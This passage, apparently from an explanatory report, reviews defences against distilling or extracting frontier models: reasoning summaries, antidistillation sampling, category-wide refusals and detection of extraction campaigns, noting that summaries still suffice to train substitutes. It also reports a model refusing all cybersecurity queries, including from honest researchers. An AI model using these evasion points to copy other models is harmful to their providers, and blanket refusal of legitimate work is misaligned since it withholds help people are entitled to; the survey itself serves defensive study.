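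Savani and colleagues present antidistillation sampling as a proof of concept, and Dai and Dong tested Knowledge Trap only in experiments. The deployed defences that Javaheri and colleagues reviewed in September 2026 are simpler. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide the full reasoning and return a summary of it with the final answer. This makes copying less convenient, but the summaries and answers still contain enough information to train a substitute. In experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, substitutes that had only this information did about as well after reinforcement learning as substitutes trained on the full reasoning.

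Some providers also refuse whole categories of requests. Anthropic stops its Claude Fable 5 model from answering cybersecurity queries, which reportedly foiled a competitor's attempt to copy the model's skills in that field. The refusal works by withholding the content from everyone, including honest security researchers.

Providers also look for groups of related queries that suggest an extraction campaign. Javaheri and colleagues consider this the most promising direction, since a single request for a mathematical proof looks the same whether it comes from a researcher or someone copying the model. But the available reports suggest that providers have so far identified campaigns only after the attackers had collected the text.
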